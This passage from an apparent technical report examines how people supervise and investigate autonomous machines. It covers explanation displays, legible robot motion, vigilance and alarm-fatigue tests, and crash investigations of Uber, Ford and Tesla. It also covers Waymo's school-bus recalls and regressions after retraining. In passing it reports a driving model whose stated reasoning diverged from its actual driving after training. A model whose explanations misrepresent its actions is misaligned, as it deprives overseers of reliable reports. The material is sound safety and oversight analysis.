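| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

Usefulness fell because the car stayed silent about some events. For the pedestrian, it fell from 4.71 to 2.39, while delaying a message made no clear difference. Some participants said the silence left them unsure whether the car had noticed the event. A safety driver faces the same uncertainty with more at stake, as happened in the CW-Net tests when the car kept stopping for cyclists that its planner was ignoring. The participants in this study were passengers with nothing to supervise, so the selective version suits a taxi better than a test car.

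Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose that the car track the driver's gaze and explain what she has missed. A message about a pedestrian is redundant if she has already looked at him but may be vital if she hasn't. They add, however, that a driver can stare at a mattress on a motorway without understanding what it means for the car. Their proposal is a framework whose explanations they have yet to test on people during a continuous automated drive.

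### Screen, voice or light

A screen can show detail, but the person has to look at it. A spoken message can reach someone whose eyes are busy, but it takes time to say. At 150 words a minute, the seven-word message about the pedestrian takes 2.8 seconds, while "Braking" alone takes less than half a second, so the urgent word should come first. A coloured light on a robot's base can show one fact at a glance, such as whether the robot is about to move, but it can't show the reason.

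*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) recommends matching the channel to a message's urgency. Routine information can go on an unobtrusive visual display, while a warning should be conspicuous and direct attention to the source of the danger. For a surgeon watching an endoscope image, the warning should mark the tissue in the image, because a message on a second monitor would make her look away.

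Displays at the edge of vision may be particularly well suited to showing how confident a car is. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which such a display showed the car's uncertainty while operators watched the road and the instruments. The display reduced their workload and improved their performance when they took over.

### Motion that reveals its goal

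A robot can also show its intention by the way it moves. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement.

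Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a gripper, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot wants the right-hand cup. The predictable path is a straight line, but a quarter of the way along it the gripper is only 2.5 cm right of centre and could be going for either cup. An observer who assumes that the robot moves efficiently can compare the detour that each goal would imply:

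detour = distance travelled so far + shortest distance still to go − shortest distance from the start

After the straight start, the detour is zero for the right-hand cup and 1.6 cm for the left-hand one, which is hard to see. If the gripper instead swings out to a point 10 cm ahead and 8 cm to the right, the detour is 1.6 cm for the right-hand cup and 6.6 cm for the left-hand one, so the left-hand cup now looks like an unlikely target.

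In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, an observer judges a goal exponentially less likely the more wasteful the robot's movement is as a way of reaching it. If the probability is proportional to exp(−detour / 2 cm), with the 2 cm chosen arbitrarily for this example, the observer gives the right-hand cup a 69% chance after the straight start and 92% after the curved one. The curved start makes the robot travel only 1.6 cm farther.

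*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual score for a whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(g* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here g* is the true goal and f(t) is a weight that is larger early in the movement. Making the goal clear at the start therefore counts more than making it clear at the end, when people can already see which cup the robot is holding.

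Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a human. They measured legibility by asking people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal, and gave higher scores to earlier correct answers. Legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The effect was statistically small, partly because people disagree about what efficient robot motion looks like. When they asked five more people how they expected the two-armed robot to reach for the object, each described a different movement.

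In a second experiment with seven degrees of exaggeration and 297 usable responses, exaggerating the robot's movement improved legibility only up to a point. A follow-up with 90 people compared the best curve with the most extreme one. Halfway through the extreme movement, people were less confident about the goal and more likely to believe that the robot was heading for neither object.

In a workplace with more than two objects, a robot arm that swings away from one may seem to be reaching for a third. *Through the Clutter* (2024) compared two ways of planning legible motion and found that they worked about equally well with five objects in a row. The study then used 20 objects and asked people to rank their five best guesses of the robot's target after each section of the movement. Anyone who plans to use legible motion at a factory bin should test it with a full bin.

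A person working with a robot may need to know more than which object it is reaching for. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) examines how people take a small object from a robot, varying how early the robot's motion shows the angle at which they must grasp it. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made collaboration more fluent when people shared a physical task with a robot.

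A policy trained by imitation may not move legibly, because the people who recorded the demonstrations were usually trying to finish the task, not inform an onlooker. Developers who add legibility should base it on the policy's real target, because vision-language-action models often reach for an object other than the one in the instruction. A supervisor can see this mistake early if the arm curves in a way that emphasizes its real target, but a curve that emphasizes the instructed object will mislead her until the last moment.

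### When an explanation makes things worse

The clearest evidence that explanations can fail to protect people comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested hospital clinicians on the causes of acute respiratory failure, such as pneumonia and heart failure, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians worked in 13 US states and viewed nine written cases. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

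Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over their baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when they used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not mitigate the harm.

The trial concerned diagnosis, not the control of a machine. The clinicians had a written case to consult, whereas a machine's supervisor may have only three seconds, so we shouldn't expect explanations to protect her better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similarly small benefit from explanations among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the influential parts of each scan raised it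 to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The study is further evidence that most of the benefit can come from the prediction itself, though it did not replicate the biased-model test.

Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study reacted to wrong explanations, possibly because they could see that what the explanation called a cyclist was a pedestrian. A clinician can't check a highlighted patch on an X-ray as easily. Designers should therefore prefer explanations that people can check against what they can see, such as a box drawn around the object a robot is about to grasp.

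Explanations will sometimes expose the machine's mistakes, and a manufacturer may be tempted to make the explanations vaguer. Omeiza and colleagues compared specific and vague explanations in a virtual-reality driving simulator with 39 passengers. Specific explanations revealed errors in what the car had perceived, such as mistaking a van for a bus, while vague ones hid every error. Passengers became more anxious when specific explanations revealed many errors, but vague explanations did not make them feel safer than specific ones that revealed few errors. Hiding the errors would also deprive a safety driver of evidence she needs.

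When an explanation falsely reassures people, they perform worse than they would with no help in cases where the machine is wrong. An overall average can hide this, just as it can hide a planner's failures in rare scenes, so the cases where the machine is wrong need a separate score.

People overloaded with information respond more slowly, often while approving of it more. *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* (Wang, 2024) compared three kinds of talking assistant in a driving simulator with 39 people. The drivers preferred to receive more information, but it may have slowed their responses to hazards. A satisfaction survey alone would have favoured the more informative assistant and missed this possible delay.

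An engineer can check whether explanations arrive too late by comparing the time of each message with the time of the person's response. If supervisors usually press the stop button before the message ends, or respond equally fast without it, the message isn't helping them intervene. The log must record when the message became visible or audible, which may be a second after the software produced it.

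Supervisors also become less vigilant when a machine is usually right. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on, and after a screen has shown "normal" a thousand times, they have little reason to look at the machine itself. To measure the decline, a test team can plant faults throughout a shift and compare the share that supervisors catch in the first and last half-hours. Eye tracking can show whether they have stopped looking at the machine.

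Alarm fatigue is a related problem in hospitals. Monitors, pumps and ventilators all sound alarms, many of which require no action, and staff who hear them all day may respond slowly, turn down the volume or silence an alarm without checking its cause. A robot's failure detector adds another alarm, and in the earlier example of a robot that fails in 5% of its runs, more than half of the detector's alarms were false.

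A more sensitive detector can therefore protect patients less. Suppose one detector catches 80% of failures but raises so many false alarms that nurses respond to only 60% of its alarms in time. The nurses would then stop 48% of failures. If another detector catches only 65% of failures but nurses respond to 95% of its alarms in time, they would stop about 62%. A hospital can watch for alarm fatigue by tracking each week how long staff take to respond and how often they silence an alarm without looking at the machine or the patient.

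### A test of prediction

Liking and trust are poor measures of an explanation, because both can rise while people get worse at supervising. An assessor should test whether people can predict what the machine will do and stop it at the right moments. The online studies of CW-Net asked people to make predictions, but a test for supervisors must also let them intervene.

1. The assessor collects recordings of the machine at work, including runs in which it makes a mistake. If there are too few real mistakes, she plants some.
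2. She recruits people who do the job, and randomly assigns them to work with or without the explanation. A third group gets explanations shuffled between recordings, so that they sound normal but don't fit the scene.
3. Each recording plays at normal speed, with the explanation arriving when it would in real use. At a chosen moment the picture freezes, and the person selects the machine's next action from four options.
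4. The recording continues, and the person can press a stop button. The assessor records the share of mistakes stopped before any harm, the time from the first visible sign to the press, and the number of times people stopped a machine that was working correctly.
5. She compares the results with pass marks that she set before the test.

The shuffled group tests whether people respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to real ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar check. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons given for a recommended insulin dose without telling the physicians.

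Suppose the assessor tests a new screen for a factory arm that sorts parts into trays. Thirty workers use the screen and thirty don't. Each sees 30 recordings in which the arm works correctly and 10 in which it makes a mistake. All the results are invented.

| Measure | Without the screen | With the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the arm (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Correct predictions, all recordings | 71% | 71% |
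| Correct predictions when the arm is right | 81% | 84% |
| Correct predictions when the arm is wrong | 40% | 31% |
| Mistakes stopped in time | 62% | 50% |
| Median time to press stop | 1.4 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Correct runs stopped by mistake | 8% | 5% |

Trust rose considerably, but prediction did not change overall. It improved slightly when the arm was right and worsened by more when the arm was wrong, which is when a supervisor matters most. If workers with shuffled explanations also rated their trust at about 5.4, the rise would probably have little to do with the content shown on the screen.

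The last row looks like an improvement, but workers with the screen may simply be pressing the button less often. Psychologists separate the ability to tell faults from normal behaviour from the general willingness to respond with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of mistakes stopped) − z(share of correct runs stopped)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. Without the screen, d′ is 0.31 + 1.41, or about 1.7, and with it d′ is 0 + 1.64, or about 1.6. The screen has mainly made the workers more reluctant to press stop, and they are no better at recognising mistakes.

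Whether that reluctance is acceptable depends on the work. If the real arm makes a mistake in 1% of its movements, then in every 1,000 movements workers without the screen would stop about 6 of the 10 mistakes and interrupt 79 correct movements. With the screen, they would stop 5 mistakes and interrupt about 50 correct movements. A factory might accept one more misplaced bracket in exchange for about 30 fewer interruptions, but a hospital would be unlikely to accept one more mistake by a surgical robot for the same benefit.

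These results come from a test in which a quarter of the recordings contained mistakes, so the workers knew that something would go wrong every few minutes. To measure vigilance, the assessor needs a second test with long shifts and few faults. If 30 workers each watch for two hours and face two planted faults an hour, together they have 60 chances to catch a fault in each hour. If they catch 48 in the first hour and 36 in the second, the share of missed faults has doubled from 20% to 40%, which the short test could not have detected.

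## Finding the cause of a failure from recorded data

When a supervisor misses a fault or has no time to stop it, engineers and investigators must work out the cause from whatever the machine recorded. They align the recordings to a single clock and look for the earliest moment when the machine's outputs stopped matching the scene. Then they propose a cause, change that one thing, and rerun that moment to see whether the failure disappears. Most accidents have several such causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented the harm.

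### What to record and what to keep

The table lists the records an investigator would want from a driverless car with ten cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The volumes are rough estimates.

| Record | Question it helps answer | Volume per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What could the car have detected? | 100 GB |
| Model version, settings and random starts | Can an engineer run the same policy again? | Under 1 MB |
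| Intermediate outputs, such as the object list | How did the software classify the object, and where did it expect the object to go? | 0.4 GB |
| Chosen and rejected paths | Did the planner consider braking? | 3.5 GB |
| Fallback interventions | Which system stopped the car? | Under 0.1 GB |
| Human inputs, with one cabin camera | Did a person steer, brake or accelerate, and where was she looking? | 4 GB |

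Sensor data takes up most of the space in a recording. Ten cameras taking ten frames a second produce about 600 MB a second, or more than 2 TB an hour. Video compression might reduce that to 43 GB an hour, but it discards detail that the network received, so an exact rerun needs uncompressed or losslessly compressed images. If lossless compression halves the size, 30 seconds of images takes 9 GB. A lidar that measures a million points a second adds about 58 GB an hour.

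Saving the network's internal activations would take even more space. With as much data per step as Lei and colleagues saved, a controller running at ten steps a second would fill about 130 GB an hour. An engineer who can rerun the policy exactly can recompute the activations instead of storing them.

A sensible builder would keep the small records for every trip and overwrite the sensor data after a few minutes unless something triggers a permanent copy. Useful triggers include a collision, a human takeover, a fallback intervention and an alarm from a failure detector. These triggers miss failures that go unnoticed, so the recorder should also save sensor data from some randomly chosen moments. Legal recording requirements leave most of these choices to the builder.

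Records of human inputs take little storage and can overturn the first account of a crash. In July 2026, federal investigators said that the driver of a Tesla that killed a woman in her Texas home had pressed the accelerator to full speed, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes this as the driver overriding the software. The pedal record can't show whether the driver meant to accelerate or mistook the pedal for the brake.

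### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with an operator at the wheel killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained a playback of the sensor data from Uber and built a timeline from it. The table condenses the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

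| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
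| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions and treated it as a new object. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software kept reclassifying her and losing the evidence of her movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

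The planner generated a path around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, steering around her was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking beyond Uber's limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which braking could build up. The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

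When the one-second period ended, the software still could not prevent the collision with the braking it was permitted to use, so it planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The cabin video shows that the operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The forward video was less reliable. The pedestrian becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much farther than the video shows.

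### How the named outputs located the fault

The table shows that the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the sensors did not miss her. The fault lay between detecting her and predicting her path, and the braking delay was a separate fault. An engineer can also estimate how much each fault mattered.

At 20 metres a second (45 mph), a car that obeys Uber's limits needs 1.4 seconds to build up to full braking and about 42 m to stop. At that speed it covers 42 m in 2.1 seconds, so a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left just enough room to stop. Removing only the one-second delay, and braking as hard as the limits allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact, would have lowered the impact speed from 39 to about 35 mph if the pedestrian had stayed in the car's path. If the car had also had the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed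 would have been about 23 mph. These rough calculations from the published figures suggest that losing track of her path mattered more than the delay.

The classifications were useful evidence because the prediction stage depended on them, so they were more than a by-product.

### The same crash with an end-to-end model

If an end-to-end model had been driving, investigators would still have the sensor data, the cabin video, the speed and the steering and braking commands. They could establish that the woman was within sensor range for more than five seconds and that the car hardly slowed. They could also find a hand-written braking delay if there were one between the network and the brakes.

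The classifications and predicted paths would be missing from the recorded data. The network might have failed to separate the pedestrian from the background, or tracked her and predicted that she would stop, or learned from its training data that people yield to cars. All three would produce the same late braking, so investigators would have to experiment on the model to tell them apart.

### Running the same moment again

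An engineer can feed the recorded sensor data into the same version of the model and check that it gives the same commands. A match shows that she has the right model and a complete recording. The other tests depend on this check, although it doesn't explain the decision.

Rerunning a controller on recorded data may not reproduce its original behavior. If the model generates each movement from random numbers, the rerun must start from the same numbers, and if its output depends on earlier frames, the rerun must include them. Parallel processors can also add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and can change a close decision. Because of this variation, comparing one run that includes a suspected cause with one that leaves it out is weak evidence. If a car stops in 70% of reruns whether or not a certain truck is there, an engineer who runs each version once has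 a 21% chance of seeing the car stop with the truck and drive on without it, which would lead her to wrongly blame the truck.

A recording also doesn't change when the controller behaves differently. If a changed model brakes early, the recorded images still show the car approaching at full speed. Uber reran the Tempe sensor data on software from September 2018 and reported that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. This helps show when the new software would first have reacted, but it is Uber's own account. The new version also differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

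### Changing one element of the scene

To find what triggered an action, an engineer can remove or alter one object and replay the scene in a simulator. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automated this search for driving systems built as a chain of stages. In one case, a simulated car stopped without warning in a roundabout behind a red truck. When the researchers removed only the truck, the car drove through.

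Almost any accident disappears if one changes enough, for example by freezing all the traffic. The method therefore looks for the smallest change that prevents the accident, and requires the scene beforehand to stay nearly the same:

Σ ‖A(t) − A′(t)‖ < ε

Here A(t) and A′(t) describe the positions and movements of the road users at time t in the original and changed runs, and ε is a small tolerance. The sum covers the time until shortly before the accident.

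Feng and colleagues then put the truck back and changed the software's settings. A network estimated the probability that the car should brake, and the car braked whenever that probability exceeded 0.1. The truck looked enough like a red light to produce an estimate of about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but raising the speed limit to 50 km/h did not.

Baidu's driving system, which they also tested, has more than 1,100 settings, so they first narrow the search to one stage. They compare the messages passed between stages in the accident run with those in the accident-free run, using the first few seconds to measure ordinary variation. They suspect the stage whose messages diverge first, provided the divergence carries through to the control commands. They tested the method on 144 accidents of 12 types and report that it can find the responsible setting.

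Calling the threshold the cause is partly a choice, since one could equally blame the network for giving a red truck a 0.2 probability of being a red light. The search finds a change that would have prevented this accident, but that change may be a bad repair. A threshold of 0.5, for example, might make the car ignore a real red light that the network rates at 0.3.

With an end-to-end model, an engineer can still remove the truck, because that test needs only the car's behaviour. But she can't search the settings in the same way, since the network's weights have no names and no messages pass between stages.

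Simulation can mislead an engineer about why a car stopped. Feng and colleagues rebuild the scene from recorded positions, so a simulated truck reflects light differently from the real one. If the car doesn't stop in the simulator, the real cause may have been glare or a dirty lens that the simulator left out. If two objects were each enough to cause the stop, removing only one may change nothing, so the engineer should also try removing both.

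Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash shows how much a simulated result depends on its assumptions. Uber's software had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, so Volvo simulated what would have happened with it on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17, because braking gave her time to get past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so the result is probably close to the best case.

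### Tracing a decision to the training data

An end-to-end model may fail because of a gap in its training data, much as a hand-designed system may fail because of a missing rule. To look for such a gap, an engineer can record the network's activations on the failed scene and search for the training scenes that produce the most similar ones. If the failed scene shows a person pushing a bicycle across the lane, and the 50 closest training scenes all show cyclists riding along it, the engineer has good reason to check whether the training data lacks scenes like the failed one.

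The network's own activations determine what counts as similar, however. If it encodes a person with a bicycle much as it encodes a parked car, the search will return parked cars even when the data contains hundreds of people with bicycles. Similar scenes also need not have influenced the decision. A more direct estimate asks how one training step on an example z would have affected the faulty action:

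change in F ≈ −η ∇F · ∇L(z)

F measures how far the model's output is from the faulty action, L(z) is the training error on example z, and η is the step size. ∇ is the list of slopes showing how F or L(z) changes with each weight. If a network had just two weights, with slopes (3, 1) for F and (2, −1) for L(z), and η were 0.01, a training step on z would lower F by 0.05, moving the model towards the faulty action.

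This describes one small training step, and the effects of millions of steps may not simply add up. The most reliable test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples and see whether the fault disappears. Retraining is expensive, and the engineer needs several models trained with those examples and several trained without them, because even models trained on identical data can differ.

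An investigator can inspect the controller's internal signals with a probe for "person in the road". If the probe's reading rises five seconds before impact and the car doesn't brake, the information was probably present but unused. Only an intervention test can show whether the signal affects the controller's commands.

### Two Ford crashes and the records they left

Investigators often can't begin these tests because the car saved too little data. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph in separate crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes what the cars recorded.

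The main BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and investigators could not determine why the record was missing. A separate data programme that sent readings to Ford had stopped five and a half minutes before impact.

In Philadelphia, the module kept five readings a second from the two seconds before the crash, and six images of 120 by 160 pixels. Two seconds before impact, the sensors reported a moving vehicle 71 m ahead and well to one side. They then reported no vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, when they registered a stationary one 15 m away. The sensors' confidence level stayed at 0, and emergency braking required a level of 5.

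These named outputs point to a detection failure. Separate signals show that the driver had not switched off emergency braking and that the system never requested it. But two seconds of data were not enough to establish whether another car, which swerved away at the last moment, had been hiding the stopped vehicles.

Some of the recorded labels were doubtful. The monitoring software classified the San Antonio driver as attentive with medium to high confidence, although he looked at the road for at most 0.4 of the last 5 seconds. It also classified the Philadelphia driver as attentive, with high confidence, although her image showed a dark object in her hand. Such a label records only the software's output, so an investigator should check it against the camera images.

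Getting the data was also difficult because Ford had to retrieve and decrypt it. Without Ford's help, investigators could not even have established that BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of one crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the other when NTSB asked about it. According to *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026), Ford said that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. The crashes do not contradict this, because a system can miss a stopped car while working as designed.

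American rules did not require Ford to record any of the BlueCruise data. A 2024 amendment lengthened the standard crash recording from 5 to 20 seconds and raised its rate from two to ten readings a second, but the required recording still doesn't cover automation. The NTSB has called for requirements to record crash data and to notify manufacturers automatically.

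## Retraining after a failure and checking the result

Once engineers have a likely cause, they can change the controller and release a new version. They then have to show that the fault is gone, that nothing else has got worse, and that the new version is as safe as the old one was supposed to be. Even the first is hard, as Waymo found with American school buses, despite having detailed recordings and owning every car in its fleet.

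### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 17 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the number of cars covered by the inquiry at about 2,000. A driverless Waymo had come out of a side street and crossed in front of a stopped bus, near students getting off. It then turned left around the bus and passed the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

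Waymo's engineers had also noticed that their cars were passing buses more often. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. The cars already had features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and deployed it widely in mid-September. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. The first event that Waymo attributes to this fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past the stop arm.

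On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a correction before its next scheduled update. It installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, so that its cars no longer prioritised moving out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a signalling school bus. On 10 December, it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the correction, so the recall recorded the defect but required no workshop visits. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

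The violations continued. On 1 December, a Waymo passed an Austin school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). It was the district's 20th case of the school year. The district had documented 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026), and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported another on 25 March. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

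On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. NHTSA found that most of the incidents reported during its first inquiry had happened after 17 November 2025, when the update was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

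Waymo called the remedy a "software hotfix" in the recall report and did not describe it as retraining. Engineers could have changed the priority by editing a rule, retraining a network or both. In December, Waymo also met the district to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" on buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). A team might use such data to retrain a network that recognises bus lights, or only to test one. Either way, the case is relevant here because a company that retrains a policy has to answer the same questions about the result.

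### How much the update fixed

Waymo's explanation covered only some of the violations that happened before the update. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025) reports that the Austin district alone filmed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. At least seven of the 19 therefore had another cause, or one that Waymo had not established. Even a perfect fix for the fault would not have addressed those cases, although Waymo says the same update included other improvements around school buses.

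The update seems to have helped in Austin. The district filmed about 1.5 violations a week before mid-November, but only four more by late January, or roughly one every two weeks of term. Some reports mention five violations in November after an earlier update. These are weak evidence against the fix, because the district's footage from that period ends on 14 November and Waymo did not finish installing the software until the 17th.

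NHTSA found that most incidents came after the update, but it compared about three months before the update with a much longer period after it. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per stopped school bus that the cars encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but the agency's November 2026 notice gives neither that number nor a count of the incidents.

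Waymo's record since March has the same gap. A car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and reports it. Waymo found the 22 September event through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The claim to outperform human drivers may well be true, since many people drive past school buses too, but it also depends on how many buses each group met.

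### The wrong answer from Michigan

No change to the car's priorities could have removed the cause of one later violation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, where staff advise driverless cars from a distance.

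An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The preliminary account shows that the car had stopped correctly and sent the agent the right question. To prevent a repeat, Waymo might have to change what the agent sees, how long the agent has to reply, or whether one person's answer can override the car's reading of the lights.

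### Correcting the examples without correcting the cause

To retrain a policy after a failure, engineers usually collect recordings of the failure, label them with the action the machine should have taken, and train the network until it produces that action. Any change in the weights that gives the right output on those recordings meets this goal. For example, a network trained on clips of school buses with flashing lights could score perfectly on those clips by learning to wait until the lights stop, to wait beside any school bus, or to wait on the streets where the clips were filmed.

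Engineers can tell the three rules apart by changing one feature at a time. The table shows what a car would do under each rule.

| Scene | Correct action | Learned "lights" | Learned "school bus" | Learned "street" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed street, bus signalling | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Filmed street, bus parked with lights off | Go | Go | Wait | Wait |
| New street, bus signalling | Wait | Wait | Wait | Go |
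| Filmed street, no bus | Go | Go | Go | Wait |

All three versions pass the first row, which is the only one that resembles the training clips. Replaying the original failures tests the new version only on that row.

Hou and Zhao's robot experiments show a limit of retraining. Adding examples with changed instructions worked well for a single task but much less well for many tasks. The model learned the cases in the examples much more readily than it learned to follow instructions in general.

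More training data can reinforce a fault. Five vehicles besides the Waymo passed the bus on 12 January, so a network trained to imitate the traffic on that street would learn to pass it too. Engineers have to decide which recordings show correct behaviour before adding them to the training data.

### Forgetting and regressions

A neural network uses the same weights for many behaviours, so a change that improves one can damage another. Forgetting is the loss of a skill when training on new material alters the weights that the skill relied on. Engineers measure it as the success rate on an old task before the new training, minus the rate afterwards. A regression is any behaviour that worked in the old version and fails in the new one, whatever the reason.

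Waymo's fault was a regression. The features for avoiding blocked buses were older than the August release and had not caused such violations before. They began to do so, although they were unchanged, after Waymo changed how the cars predicted other road users.

Robot models have shown similar regressions. After NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 for better reasoning, the model's text matched its driving less well. In Yee and colleagues' simulator, the instruments strayed from their entry points more often as training reduced the policy's imitation error. In both cases, the researchers found the problem only because they measured something other than the training target.

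Forgetting is less severe in large pretrained models than older work on small networks suggested. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) taught robot policies one task after another while mixing in some examples from earlier tasks (replay). A small amount of replay sometimes prevented forgetting entirely in the pretrained models, while smaller policies trained from scratch forgot much more. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models and a simulated robot arm, and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than copying supplied examples because it changed the model's outputs less.

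These results make retraining more attractive, but they concern average success on tasks that the researchers chose to retest. An average can stay the same while individual behaviours change. Suppose the old and new versions of a driving policy each pass 970 of 1,000 recorded scenes. The new version may pass 20 scenes that the old one failed and fail 20 that the old one passed. If the 20 new failures all involve people in wheelchairs, the new version is much worse for them, even though the overall score is still 97%. The team should therefore compare the versions scene by scene and examine every new failure.

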